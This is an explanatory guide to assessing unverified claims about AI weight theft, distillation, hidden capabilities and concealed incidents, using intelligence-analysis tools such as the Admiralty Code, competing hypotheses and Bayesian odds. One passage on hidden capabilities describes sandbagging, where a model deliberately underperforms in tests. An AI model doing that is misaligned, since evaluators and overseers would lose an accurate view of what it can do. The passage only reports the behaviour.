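# How to judge unverified claims about AI model theft, hidden capabilities and concealed incidents

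## What makes these claims hard to check

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that "we have information" that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to build its new model, K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). Kratsios published no evidence (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026), and AI researchers disagreed over whether the two models' release dates made the copying possible.

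Policymakers and researchers hear many claims that someone has stolen a model, that a developer has capabilities it has not shown, or that a company has concealed an accident. The person making the claim may well have seen something, but those who must respond usually have not. Intelligence analysts have had this problem for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI.

### Three kinds of claim

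The most serious theft claim concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, which makes them difficult but possible to get out of a company. (Helen Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.) A thief would gain the model's abilities without the research team, months of work or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could modify the model at will.

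Distillation, by contrast, means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies behaviour and needs no access to the weights. The copier can question the model through the same paid interface as any other customer and train on the answers. Developers routinely do this to their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation" in the week of his accusation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objected to large-scale, covert distillation of a competitor's model. Even that cannot steal a model wholesale, as Toner explained, but it lets the copier speed up or skip some phases of building its own.

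Thieves also take documents, code and data. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and taken information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner noted that a valuable training secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change jobs. So "they stole the model" can refer to at least three different kinds of event, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The Reuters story on Moonshot opened with the word "stole", although the accusation was of distillation.

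Theft of a model's weights is hard to check because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a thief who runs the copy privately gives outsiders nothing to compare with the developer's model. Apart from the thief, the developer might know of the theft if it kept records of who opened the storage and how much data left the network, and if the intruder did not tamper with those records. A foreign intelligence service might also know, but be unwilling to explain how.

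Distillation leaves more evidence, but most of it is in the victim's customer records. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. Even the owner of such records has to rely on inference to interpret them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The article argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a given campaign yields.

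A hidden capability is something a model can do that outsiders do not know about. Often the developer knows about it and withholds it, either by using the model only internally or by releasing it with some functions switched off. Toner told the senators that developers increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work, and that the companies decide what the public hears about progress, when, and in what form. An unreleased model runs on private computers, and its test results and usage logs stay there too. Outsiders see only faint signs, perhaps a burst of new products or an employee's hint on social media, and each sign has several ordinary explanations. Developers also have some reason to leave rumours of a secret breakthrough uncorrected, since investors and recruits like to hear them.

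A model can also have an ability that doesn't show up in tests. The model may underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may prompt it badly or give it too little time or too few tools. In such cases, it is possible that nobody knows whether the ability exists, including the developer. One successful demonstration would prove that it exists, but because no number of failed tests can quite rule it out, the accusation is very hard to refute and can easily persist.

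The third kind of claim is that a company has concealed an accident, a security breach or a case of harmful model behaviour. The engineers on duty would know first, then managers and lawyers, and occasionally a customer or contractor. The evidence would be incident logs, internal messages and perhaps a hurried software fix, all of which belong to the company. Employees who speak out take a risk because, according to Toner, existing whistleblower laws focus on outright illegal activity and leave most AI whistleblowing unprotected. As a result, fewer reports get out, and those that do tend to come from anonymous or former employees, whose access and motives the reader cannot examine.

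### Four states of a claim

It helps to record a claim's status before asking whether it is true. A claim is *confirmed* when evidence that others can examine leaves no serious alternative, as when a trial has tested it. The case against Ding was confirmed in this sense by the verdict.

A claim is *corroborated* when a second source supports it without drawing on the first. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions to collect model outputs for distillation. Anthropic also named DeepSeek, based on its own customer records. Anthropic's report adds some support because the two companies used different data. It adds less than a report from a disinterested party would, because both companies compete with DeepSeek and outsiders have to trust each company's reading of its own logs.

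An *uncorroborated* claim rests on one source, however senior, as Kratsios's statement about K3 did when he posted it. Some claims are also *uncheckable for now*, meaning that no evidence within reach could settle them. This depends on who is checking. Toner described an arrangement in which an auditor works inside a company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement, and such an auditor could quickly check claims that a newspaper never could. It can also depend on whether the accused cooperates. American intelligence agencies judged that a conclusive answer on the origin of Covid-19 would most likely need China's cooperation, according to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*.

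Claims are harder to check when they concern a decision that may not have been made yet. Sherman Kent, an early theorist of American intelligence analysis, wrote in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964 that analysts sometimes have to estimate the "literally unknowable", such as whether a foreign government would lengthen the runways at an airfield when it might not yet have made up its mind. A claim that someone copied a file last March has an answer that at least one person knows, but a claim that a developer will keep its next model for internal use may not have an answer yet, even inside the company.

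A claim in any of the four states can be true or false. Two sources can corroborate a false claim if both made the same mistake, and a correct claim may have no corroboration.

The most common way to misjudge how well supported a claim is is circular reporting, in which one original report is repeated in several places and readers count it as several reports. The accusation against Moonshot soon had its own entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). The post, the wire story and this entry all trace back to one source. The entry's AI-generated summary states flatly that the company's actions "constitute intellectual property theft", although the explanation beneath it calls the theft "alleged" and a notice adds that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

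The base rate, or how often events of this kind happen, also matters. It is poorly known for weight theft and concealed incidents. Known cases give only a minimum, because they leave out thefts that nobody noticed and incidents that companies successfully hid.

### Likelihood and confidence

Knowing the state of a claim is not enough to establish its probability. American intelligence agencies express probability under rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), contains these rules. It distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence, which people confuse in ordinary speech. Likelihood is how probable the event is. Analytic confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources,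 the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the topic.

For likelihood, analysts choose from one of two sets of words, each tied to a range of percentages:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
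| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale does not include 0 or 100 per cent. "Likely" covers a wide range, from just over 50 per cent to 80 per cent, which many readers would not guess from the word alone.

The directive does not define the three levels of confidence, but agencies often define them in their assessments, as ODNI (2021) did in its assessment of foreign threats to the 2020 US elections. High confidence generally means that several sources provide consistent, high-quality reporting with few gaps and little potential for deception, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not of high enough quality or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, dated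 or poorly corroborated, or that the sources are questionable.

The same assessment includes a judgement that was likely but weakly supported. Criminals had disrupted election preparations in some US states with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The agencies judged that the criminals "probably did not" act on behalf of a state, and added in a separate sentence that they had low confidence in this. On the scale above, "probably" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance that the criminals acted for themselves. The low confidence means that the agencies had little evidence for that figure. They had no indications of state direction, but they did not know whether the criminals had targeted election networks specifically or local governments in general.

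ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The distinction matters most when new evidence arrives. An analyst may give a 50 per cent chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a thinly supported rumour being true. The results of earlier tosses should not change the estimate for the coin, but a single good document could move the estimate for the rumour to 10 or 90 per cent.

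Intelligence agencies looking at much the same material can differ in how likely they think a claim is and how confident they are in that judgment. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024*, published in January 2025, reviewed the unexplained symptoms reported by American diplomats and other officials, widely known as Havana syndrome. Most agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and five of them held that view with moderate confidence or better. One agency saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon on a small number of people, but it had low confidence in that judgment. A reader who saw only the phrase "roughly even chance" would misread the overall assessment.

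Officials do not always state both how likely a claim is and how confident they are in that judgement. In April 2021 the White House told reporters that the agencies assessed "with low to moderate confidence" that Russian intelligence officers had encouraged attacks on American troops in Afghanistan, partly through payments. According to the transcript at the American Presidency Project, the confidence was modest partly because the judgement relied in part on what detainees had said. But the White House did not say how likely the agencies thought the claim was, so a listener could not tell whether they considered it 60 or 90 per cent probable.

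The National Intelligence University (2024), itself part of the intelligence system, criticised the scheme in a paper written in 2019 and released five years later. It objected that agencies used different criteria for the three confidence levels, that many products seemed to default to "moderate", and that the same factors fed into both likelihood and confidence. In its example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but has low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because evidence too poor to trust cannot support a probability of 95 per cent. The objection seems right, and it suggests a working rule that low-confidence estimates should stay away from the ends of the probability scale unless the base rate alone puts them there. Analysts can also examine the basis of a judgement more closely with tools such as the Admiralty Code, which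 grades the source and the report separately, and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which scores evidence against rival explanations.

The requirements of ICD 203, the US directive on standards for intelligence analysis, make a fair checklist for a White House adviser's post on X, even though they don't bind the adviser. "We have information" meets none of them. The phrase includes no likelihood, confidence level or description of the source.

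### Two errors

Someone responding to such a claim can make the mistake of believing a false report or dismissing a true one. If the evidence stays the same, requiring stronger proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Only better evidence reduces both, and with AI claims the accuser or the accused usually holds that evidence.

Believing a false theft report can lead to penalties for an innocent company and a mistaken view of a rival. Toner thought there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but warned that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft, because Chinese researchers are also innovative. Dismissing a true report also does harm, some of it permanent. Nobody can take back a copied file, and an incident that outsiders dismiss may happen again at another company that never heard about it.

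The amount of proof needed depends on the response being considered. An article in Just Security proposed, as a first step, putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the US Entity List, which restricts companies' access to American technology. Listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts. The article reserved full blocking sanctions for companies that did not change their conduct, and acknowledged that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

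## Grading the source and the report

Whether anyone has "reasonable cause to believe" an accusation depends partly on who made it and partly on what it contains. The Admiralty Code grades these separately. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the report's credibility. A grade of B3 means that someone judged the source usually reliable and the report possibly true. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). The US Army and NATO later adopted it.

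### What the letters and numbers mean

NATO's guidance gives each grade a label and a definition. *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012) sets out the definitions in full before criticising them. The tables below keep the official labels and shorten the definitions.

| Letter | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
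| B | Usually reliable | Past use was successful, but some doubt remains in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use supports some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | Past use showed that the source deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Nobody has used the source before |

| Number | Label | When it applies |
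|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly has a different origin from the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is lacking, but the report fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The report tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The report contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
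| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare the report with |

The grader must judge the letter and the number separately. A trusted source can pass on an unlikely story (A5), and a habitual liar can tell one that others have confirmed (E1). If the grader lets the source's reputation influence the number, the reader will count that reputation twice.

F means that the grader cannot judge the source's reliability, and 6 means that the grader cannot judge whether the report is true. Readers can easily mistake them for the worst grades because they come last on their scales, after the grades for liars and contradicted reports. An engineer who contacts a regulator for the first time gets an F, however honest, and a report of something without precedent may well get a 6. Many claims about AI companies therefore start at F6, and the sensible response is to look for more evidence.

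Even trained people misread F, treating an unknown source much like a bad one. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) asked US Army officers to guess a report's missing number from its letter. Most thought the letter gave a clue to the number. When the letter was F, these officers gave a 5 an average probability of 21 per cent and a 1 an average of 9 per cent.

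One letter also has to cover the source's record, access to the facts, competence to understand them, and motive. NATO's definitions mention only past use, and Besombes and colleagues objected that this ignores the circumstances of the current report. A finance manager at an AI company may have been right about every funding round and still misunderstand an engineer's remark about a test. A researcher with an excellent record may resent the company after losing a dispute with it. Graders can show these differences by writing a line on each quality beside the letter.

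The numbers have a similar problem. Besombes and colleagues pointed out that a report supported by some sources and contradicted by others can meet the definitions of both a 1 and a 5, and that even a 1 does not guarantee that a report is true. Grades 3 to 5 depend largely on how well a report fits what the analyst already believes about the target, so a true report that a company has acted out of character will tend to get a 4 or a 5.

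### How people use the code in practice

In the 1960s, the researchers Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades on reports from a US Army field exercise. Samet recounts that fewer than half of the reports had any. Of the grades that officers did give, 87 per cent were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. Officers can comfortably give a B2 because it lets them recommend a report without committing themselves to it, but readers learn very little from a grade that appears on about three out of four graded reports.

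In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course gave a different letter from the school's model answer about 15 per cent of the time, and a different number 49 per cent of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their grading.

Samet tested 37 army captains twice, two weeks apart, near the end of a military intelligence course. Ten of them treated the letter and the number as independent, as the army's manual required. The other 27 expected good sources to come with good numbers and bad sources with bad ones. When Samet asked directly whether they could make the two judgements independently, 24 of the 37 said no.

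The captains also estimated how likely a report with each grade was to be true, averaging 96 per cent for A1 and 14 per cent for E5. When the letter and number clashed, they mostly followed the number. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75 per cent chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) 38 per cent. A drop of two letter grades lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of one number grade.

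The officers largely agreed on the order of the grades but disagreed widely about what each one meant. One captain gave a report from a "fairly reliable" source a 40 per cent chance of being true, and another gave it 80. These results may make the code look better than it is, because Samet had excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent.

Kelly and colleagues ran two larger experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six combinations of letter and number with no report attached. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report graded that way would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They rated everything except trustworthiness twice, so the researchers could see whether participants repeated their answers.

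The letter and the number in the grade affected most ratings about equally. A better number raised the ratings more when the letter was also good. The analysts rated E1 as somewhat more accurate than A5, but showed no such preference between milder mismatches such as A3 and C1. The public showed no preference in either case. When rating trustworthiness, however, the analysts gave more weight to the letter, even though the question was about the information and not its source. So a reader who asks whether a claim can be trusted may give its source more weight than one who asks whether it is accurate.

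Samet's captains had relied much more heavily on the number. Kelly and colleagues suggest this was because Samet attached the grades to a plausible message, such as a warning that the enemy would attack a camp. That seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it by running the same experiment with and without a message.

The results on consistency are harder to interpret. An earlier study by Mandel and others had found that people repeated their answers most closely when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, and less closely when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this result came from the scoring formula, which tends to give smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where ratings of A1 and E5 usually fall, so they used one that mildly penalises extreme answers. Analysts were then most consistent on partly mismatched grades such as A3,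 and least consistent on matching ones. Among the public, the only clear difference was that people were more consistent on partly mismatched grades than on clashing ones.

When Kelly and colleagues applied their formula to the earlier data, the advantage of matching grades disappeared there too. They judged the evidence inconclusive, which is fair because one formula favours extreme answers and the other penalises them. Analysts and the public responded similarly, although only 62 per cent of the analysts said they already knew the scales.

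Another pair of experiments tested how analysts respond to new information about their sources' reliability. The first used a few pieces of intelligence and two levels of reliability, and the second used more sources and a five-point scale. Analysts were less likely to change their judgement significantly when they had a large amount of material. The scale also differed between the experiments, so volume may not fully explain the result. Still, analysts who discover that a source is a fraud after finishing a long assessment would do well to work out the conclusion again without that source instead of adjusting the old one.

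Samet and Kelly's team used hypothetical reports, so they had no true answers to check the ratings against. Their experiments show that people read the grades differently, but not whether analysts who use the code reach better conclusions than those who don't.

Samet proposed replacing the letter and number with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives a formal procedure that starts with the report's credibility and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. Both methods end with a judgement about the report itself. For claims about AI, it seems best to keep the letter and number as working notes and then give a probability, because the decision-maker needs one.

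### Long chains, false records and copied reports

Some faults in the code would remain even if everyone read the grades the same way. A grade usually describes the last person in a chain. When Reuters reported Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot, it deserved an A or B as a source for what Kratsios had written, but that grade does not carry over to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable. A reliable journalist may be quoting an employee who heard the story from a colleague, who may have misunderstood it. American analysts relied on such a chain for the claims of Curveball, an informant whose fabrications about biological weapons helped motivate the invasion of Iraq, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020). A careful grader grades each link separately and treats the chain as no more reliable than its weakest link.

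A source can also build a good record to deceive. During the Second World War, the British security service, MI5, controlled Germany's spies in Britain and had them send accurate but mostly harmless information until the Germans trusted them. One of these double agents, Juan Pujol, sent a warning of the Normandy landings in June 1944, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais, and the Germans kept strong forces there. On his record, Pujol deserved an A. His reports also seemed to draw on 27 sub-agents, all of whom he and MI5 had invented.

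The Germans were counting one source as many, and the Admiralty Code does little to prevent that mistake. A grader may give a report a 1 only when certain that it has a separate origin. But the 1 does not show how the grader established this or which earlier report the new one supposedly confirms, and the code has no third character for independence.

Formal versions of the code can have the same gap. Besombes and colleagues proposed a formula in which each report starts with a value *v* between 0 and 1, equal to the reliability of its source. An operator then assigns each pair of reports a correlation *α*, from −1 if one flatly contradicts the other to +1 if it fully confirms it. The new value of a report is

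*v\** = (Σ *αv* + *n*) / 2*n*

where *n* is the number of reports that bear on it, including itself, and the sum covers all of them. Suppose that two sources, each with a reliability of 0.8, contradict each other completely. Each report gets (0.8 − 0.8 + 2) / 4, or 0.5. If nine more accounts with the same reliability now repeat one of the reports, its value rises to (8 − 0.8 + 11) / 22, or about 0.83, although nobody has learned anything new. The formula has no term for dependence between sources, so the operator has to notice the copies and remove them.

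People often fail to account for overlap between pieces of evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

### A worked example: the Supermicro spy chips

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. They reported that a Chinese military unit had arranged for factories in China to add tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. The chips supposedly gave the attackers a hidden way into the servers. Robertson and Riley also reported that Amazon had found the chips in 2015 while examining a company it planned to buy, and had told the US authorities. According to them, investigators then found that the operation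 had affected almost 30 companies, including Apple.

The reporters cited 17 anonymous people, including six current and former national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud business and three senior insiders at Apple. That is a large number for an investigative story, but the article said they had confirmed the tampering "and other elements of the attacks", so a reader could not tell how many knew about the chips first-hand or how many had heard about them from one another.

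Bloomberg did not produce a chip, and it published no documents and no photograph of a real chip. One source described seeing photographs and X-ray images in a report by Amazon's security team, so the story implied that physical evidence existed, but readers saw only illustrations.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied the story. Apple said that it had never found malicious chips in any server, that it had investigated Bloomberg's earlier questions and found nothing, and that it was under no gag order. Amazon said it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in its systems. These denials were more specific than the responses companies often give to such reports, which are to decline to comment or to say that they take security seriously. The companies had an obvious motive to deny a breach, but Apple and Amazon could inspect their own servers, and investors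 could have sued over such specific denials if a chip had turned up later.

On the day of publication, a reader could reasonably have given Bloomberg Businessweek a B for its reliability in reporting what its sources had told it. The sources themselves were an F, because readers knew neither their names nor their records, although Bloomberg's editors could have graded them. For the report's credibility, the 17 sources might seem to justify a 1, but that grade requires certainty that they were independent of one another. The operation was technically possible and fitted what was known about Chinese espionage, but the denials counted against it, so the best grade was probably a 3 (possibly true).

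Within days the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security expert quoted by name in the article, said in an interview that he had explained to the reporters how such an implant could work in theory. He found it strange how closely the published account matched his explanation. Some of the detail may therefore have come from the reporters' own research, with sources merely agreeing to it. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. That result deserves less weight because Supermicro had hired the firm.

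Bloomberg did not retract the story. In February 2021 the same reporters published a longer one based on interviews with more than 50 people, a few of whom spoke on the record this time. It described years of American investigations into tampering with Supermicro's products. Some interviewees from private companies were repeating what FBI officials had told them in briefings, so their accounts may come from a single source. Supermicro rejected this story as well.

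Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips in the eight years since the first report. If the operation was as large as Bloomberg described, many boards passed through data centres whose owners had good reason to inspect them after October 2018, and a researcher who found a chip would have become famous. The attackers may have altered only a few boards, which the government then seized and classified. The lack of a specimen is therefore strong evidence against the story, but it doesn't quite disprove it.

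| What the grade covers | October 2018 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Businessweek, on what its sources told it | B | B |
| The anonymous sources, as readers saw them | F | F |
| The claim that Chinese agents added chips to the boards | 3 | 4 |

The source keeps its B because a source's record should include only settled cases, and this one is not settled. The broader claim that American investigators worried about tampering with Supermicro's products deserves a better grade than the claim about the chips, perhaps a 3, because a few people have supported it under their own names.

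### Questions for AI sources

For any source, it helps to know how many people the information passed through before it was reported, and what the source would lose by being wrong. Which other questions to ask depends on who the source is.

- For a current employee: did they see the log or test result themselves, or did a colleague describe it? Does their job give them access to it? Could they show a document to a regulator in confidence? Employees often own shares in the company, so a rumour of a breakthrough may benefit them. A report of an accident is more likely to cost them something, which counts in its favour.
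- For a former employee: did they leave before or after the event? Did they leave on bad terms or join a competitor? Does an agreement with the company limit what they can say?
- For a rival company: is it describing its own records, such as customer logs, or guessing what happened on someone else's computers? Would it gain from sanctions on the accused? Will it let an outsider examine the data?
- For a government: which agency made the judgement, and did it state a likelihood and a level of confidence? Did the agency collect the information itself, or did it come from the company making the accusation? If it came from the company, the two count as one source.
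- For an anonymous account: has it correctly reported specific facts before they became public? Are its failed predictions still visible? Anyone can post twenty guesses and delete the nineteen that were wrong. Without a record that others can check, the account is an F, and the grader should look for a detail in the post that someone could verify.

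## Comparing rival explanations

A grade such as F3 covers a single report. Someone who has also read the company's denial and several follow-up stories needs to decide which explanation best fits them all. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a procedure for this called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which appeared in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A 2004 US law, passed after the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq, required agencies to use such structured techniques, according to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). ACH is one of the best-known techniques, and American and British government handbooks recommend it.

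### The eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a method, ACH, in which the analyst compares all the explanations at once. Analysts commonly start instead with the explanation they find most likely and check whether the evidence supports it. Heuer objected that the evidence usually does support it, because most evidence fits several explanations.

Suppose that a technology news site, citing one unnamed engineer, reports that intruders have stolen the weights of a laboratory's newest model. The first step is to list the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of them all. Four would do here:

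- Theft: someone copied the full weights.
- Lesser breach: an intruder got in but took something else, such as code or documents.
- Honest mistake: the engineer misread a harmless event, such as a security drill.
- Planted story: someone invented the theft to damage the laboratory.

Heuer distinguished unproven explanations, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. He advised analysts to drop only the disproved ones. Deception was his main example, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. The possibility that a story was planted therefore stays on the list even if there is no evidence for it yet. He thought more than seven explanations might be unmanageable.

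In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence for and against each explanation. The list includes the analyst's own assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.

The third step is to draw up a matrix, with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and fill it in one row at a time. This helps the analyst find the diagnostic evidence, which is much more probable under one explanation than under another. Heuer's example of undiagnostic evidence was a fever, from which a doctor can conclude that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. He let analysts choose their own symbols. Later versions use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), as in this invented matrix:

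| Evidence | Theft | Lesser breach | Honest mistake | Planted story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer describes the laboratory's storage system correctly | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| The laboratory reset all staff passwords the night before | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| The laboratory says that it takes security seriously | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The laboratory tells the police about an intrusion | +2 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
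| An outside auditor finds no outgoing transfer large enough for the weights | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of the negative scores | −2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Fourth, the analyst moves evidence that fits every explanation to a separate list. Here, that is the statement about taking security seriously. The analyst can also reword the explanations at this stage, or merge two that no evidence can distinguish.

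Fifth, the analyst works down the columns and ranks the explanations from least to most contradicted by the evidence. The order is the lesser breach, the honest mistake, the theft and the planted story. The theft has more evidence in its favour than the honest mistake (+4 against +3), but it ranks lower because only the negative scores count. Heuer reasoned that anyone can collect a long list of facts that fit a reasonable explanation, while a single contradictory fact may be enough to reject it. However, he called the resulting order rough and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision.

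The sixth step is to ask what would happen if the most important evidence were wrong. The case against theft depends entirely on the auditor's finding. If the intruder altered the network records, or an employee carried the weights out on a drive, the −2 no longer applies and theft scores the same as the lesser breach. The analyst should therefore find out where the auditor got the records.

Seventh, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is, not only the favourite. Heuer noted that a favourite judged "probably true" could still have up to a 45 per cent chance of being wrong.

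Finally, the analyst names future events that would change the conclusion. A copy of the model offered for sale would point to theft, and a criminal charge that covers only stolen documents would point to the lesser breach. Writing down these events in advance makes them harder to explain away if they happen.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The ranking in the fifth step ignores base rates and supporting evidence. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, an explanation with four scores of +2 and one of −2 ranks below a rival with three zeros, a +1 and a −1, although almost nothing supports the rival. They suggest that the rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper meant universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. A claim that someone copied a particular file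 last March is not universal, and one conflicting fact rarely rules it out.

The ranking can also depend on where an analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Suppose five facts count mildly against explanation A, for a total of −5, and three facts count more strongly against explanation B. An analyst who scores each of those three facts at −2 gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. A colleague who reserves −2 for extreme cases gives B a total of −3 and prefers B, even though the two agree about the evidence.

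Probabilities avoid these problems. Heuer suggested that each cell could hold the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true.

With a single claim, the calculation starts from the *prior odds*, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence arrives. If the prior probability of theft is 2 per cent, the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines them:

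new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the news report is ten times more likely to appear if the theft happened than if it didn't. The odds of theft then rise to 10 to 49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17 per cent.

Counting cases shows why the figure is lower than many people expect. Imagine 1,000 laboratories, 20 of which have had their weights stolen. If such reports appear for about half of those 20 and about 5 per cent of the other 980, there will be 10 true reports and 49 false ones. Training people to count in this way seems to help. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which only 53 per cent of intelligence analysts consistently chose the option they had just rated more probable. After brief training, 83 per cent did.

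If a second news site also reports the theft, the effect on the odds depends on where it got the story. If it has its own source, and its report is also ten times likelier if the theft happened, the odds rise to 100 to 49, or about 67 per cent. If it is repeating the first site, its report adds much less. Editors may be slightly more likely to repeat true stories than false ones, say 60 per cent of the true ones and 50 per cent of the false ones. That gives a ratio of 1.2, so the odds rise only to 12 to 49, or about 20 per cent.

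The result also depends on the prior. The first report would raise a prior of 0.5 per cent only to about 5 per cent, but it would raise a prior of 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. An analyst who isn't sure of the prior should give the range of resulting probabilities.

When there are several explanations, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The next table shows this calculation for the two strongest pieces of evidence in the invented case. The calculation starts from the 17 per cent for theft and divides the rest among the other explanations. All the inputs are illustrative.

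| | Theft | Lesser breach | Honest mistake | Planted story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the first news report | 17% | 30% | 33% | 20% |
| Chance that the laboratory would report an intrusion to the police | 80% | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the auditor would find no large transfer | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability given both facts | 12% | 73% | 13% | 2% |
| Probability given only the police report | 39% | 51% | 9% | 1% |

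The probabilities rank the explanations in the same order as the ACH matrix, but they also show that the lesser breach is far ahead. If the auditor's finding turns out to be worthless, theft and the lesser breach tie in the matrix, but the lesser breach is still ahead in the calculation because it started out more probable.

An analyst can use Admiralty grades in the same calculation. In an example from Karvetski and Mandel, police think it 75 per cent likely that a graffiti suspect is a street artist and not a gang member. An F3 informant, whom the analyst expects to be right 55 per cent of the time, agrees. The likelihood ratio is 55/45, or about 1.2, so the probability rises only to 79 per cent. An A1 informant, expected to be right 95 per cent of the time, then says that the suspect is a gang member. This likelihood ratio is 19 in favour of a gang member, and the probability of a street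 artist falls to 16 per cent.

The main danger is that the result looks like a measurement even though it is based on guesses. Small disagreements about each ratio also grow when people multiply many ratios together, as happened in the Rootclaim debate, a public contest over the origin of Covid-19. It is therefore better to use a few strong pieces of evidence than many weak ones, and to repeat the calculation with less favourable numbers.

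### Silence and denial

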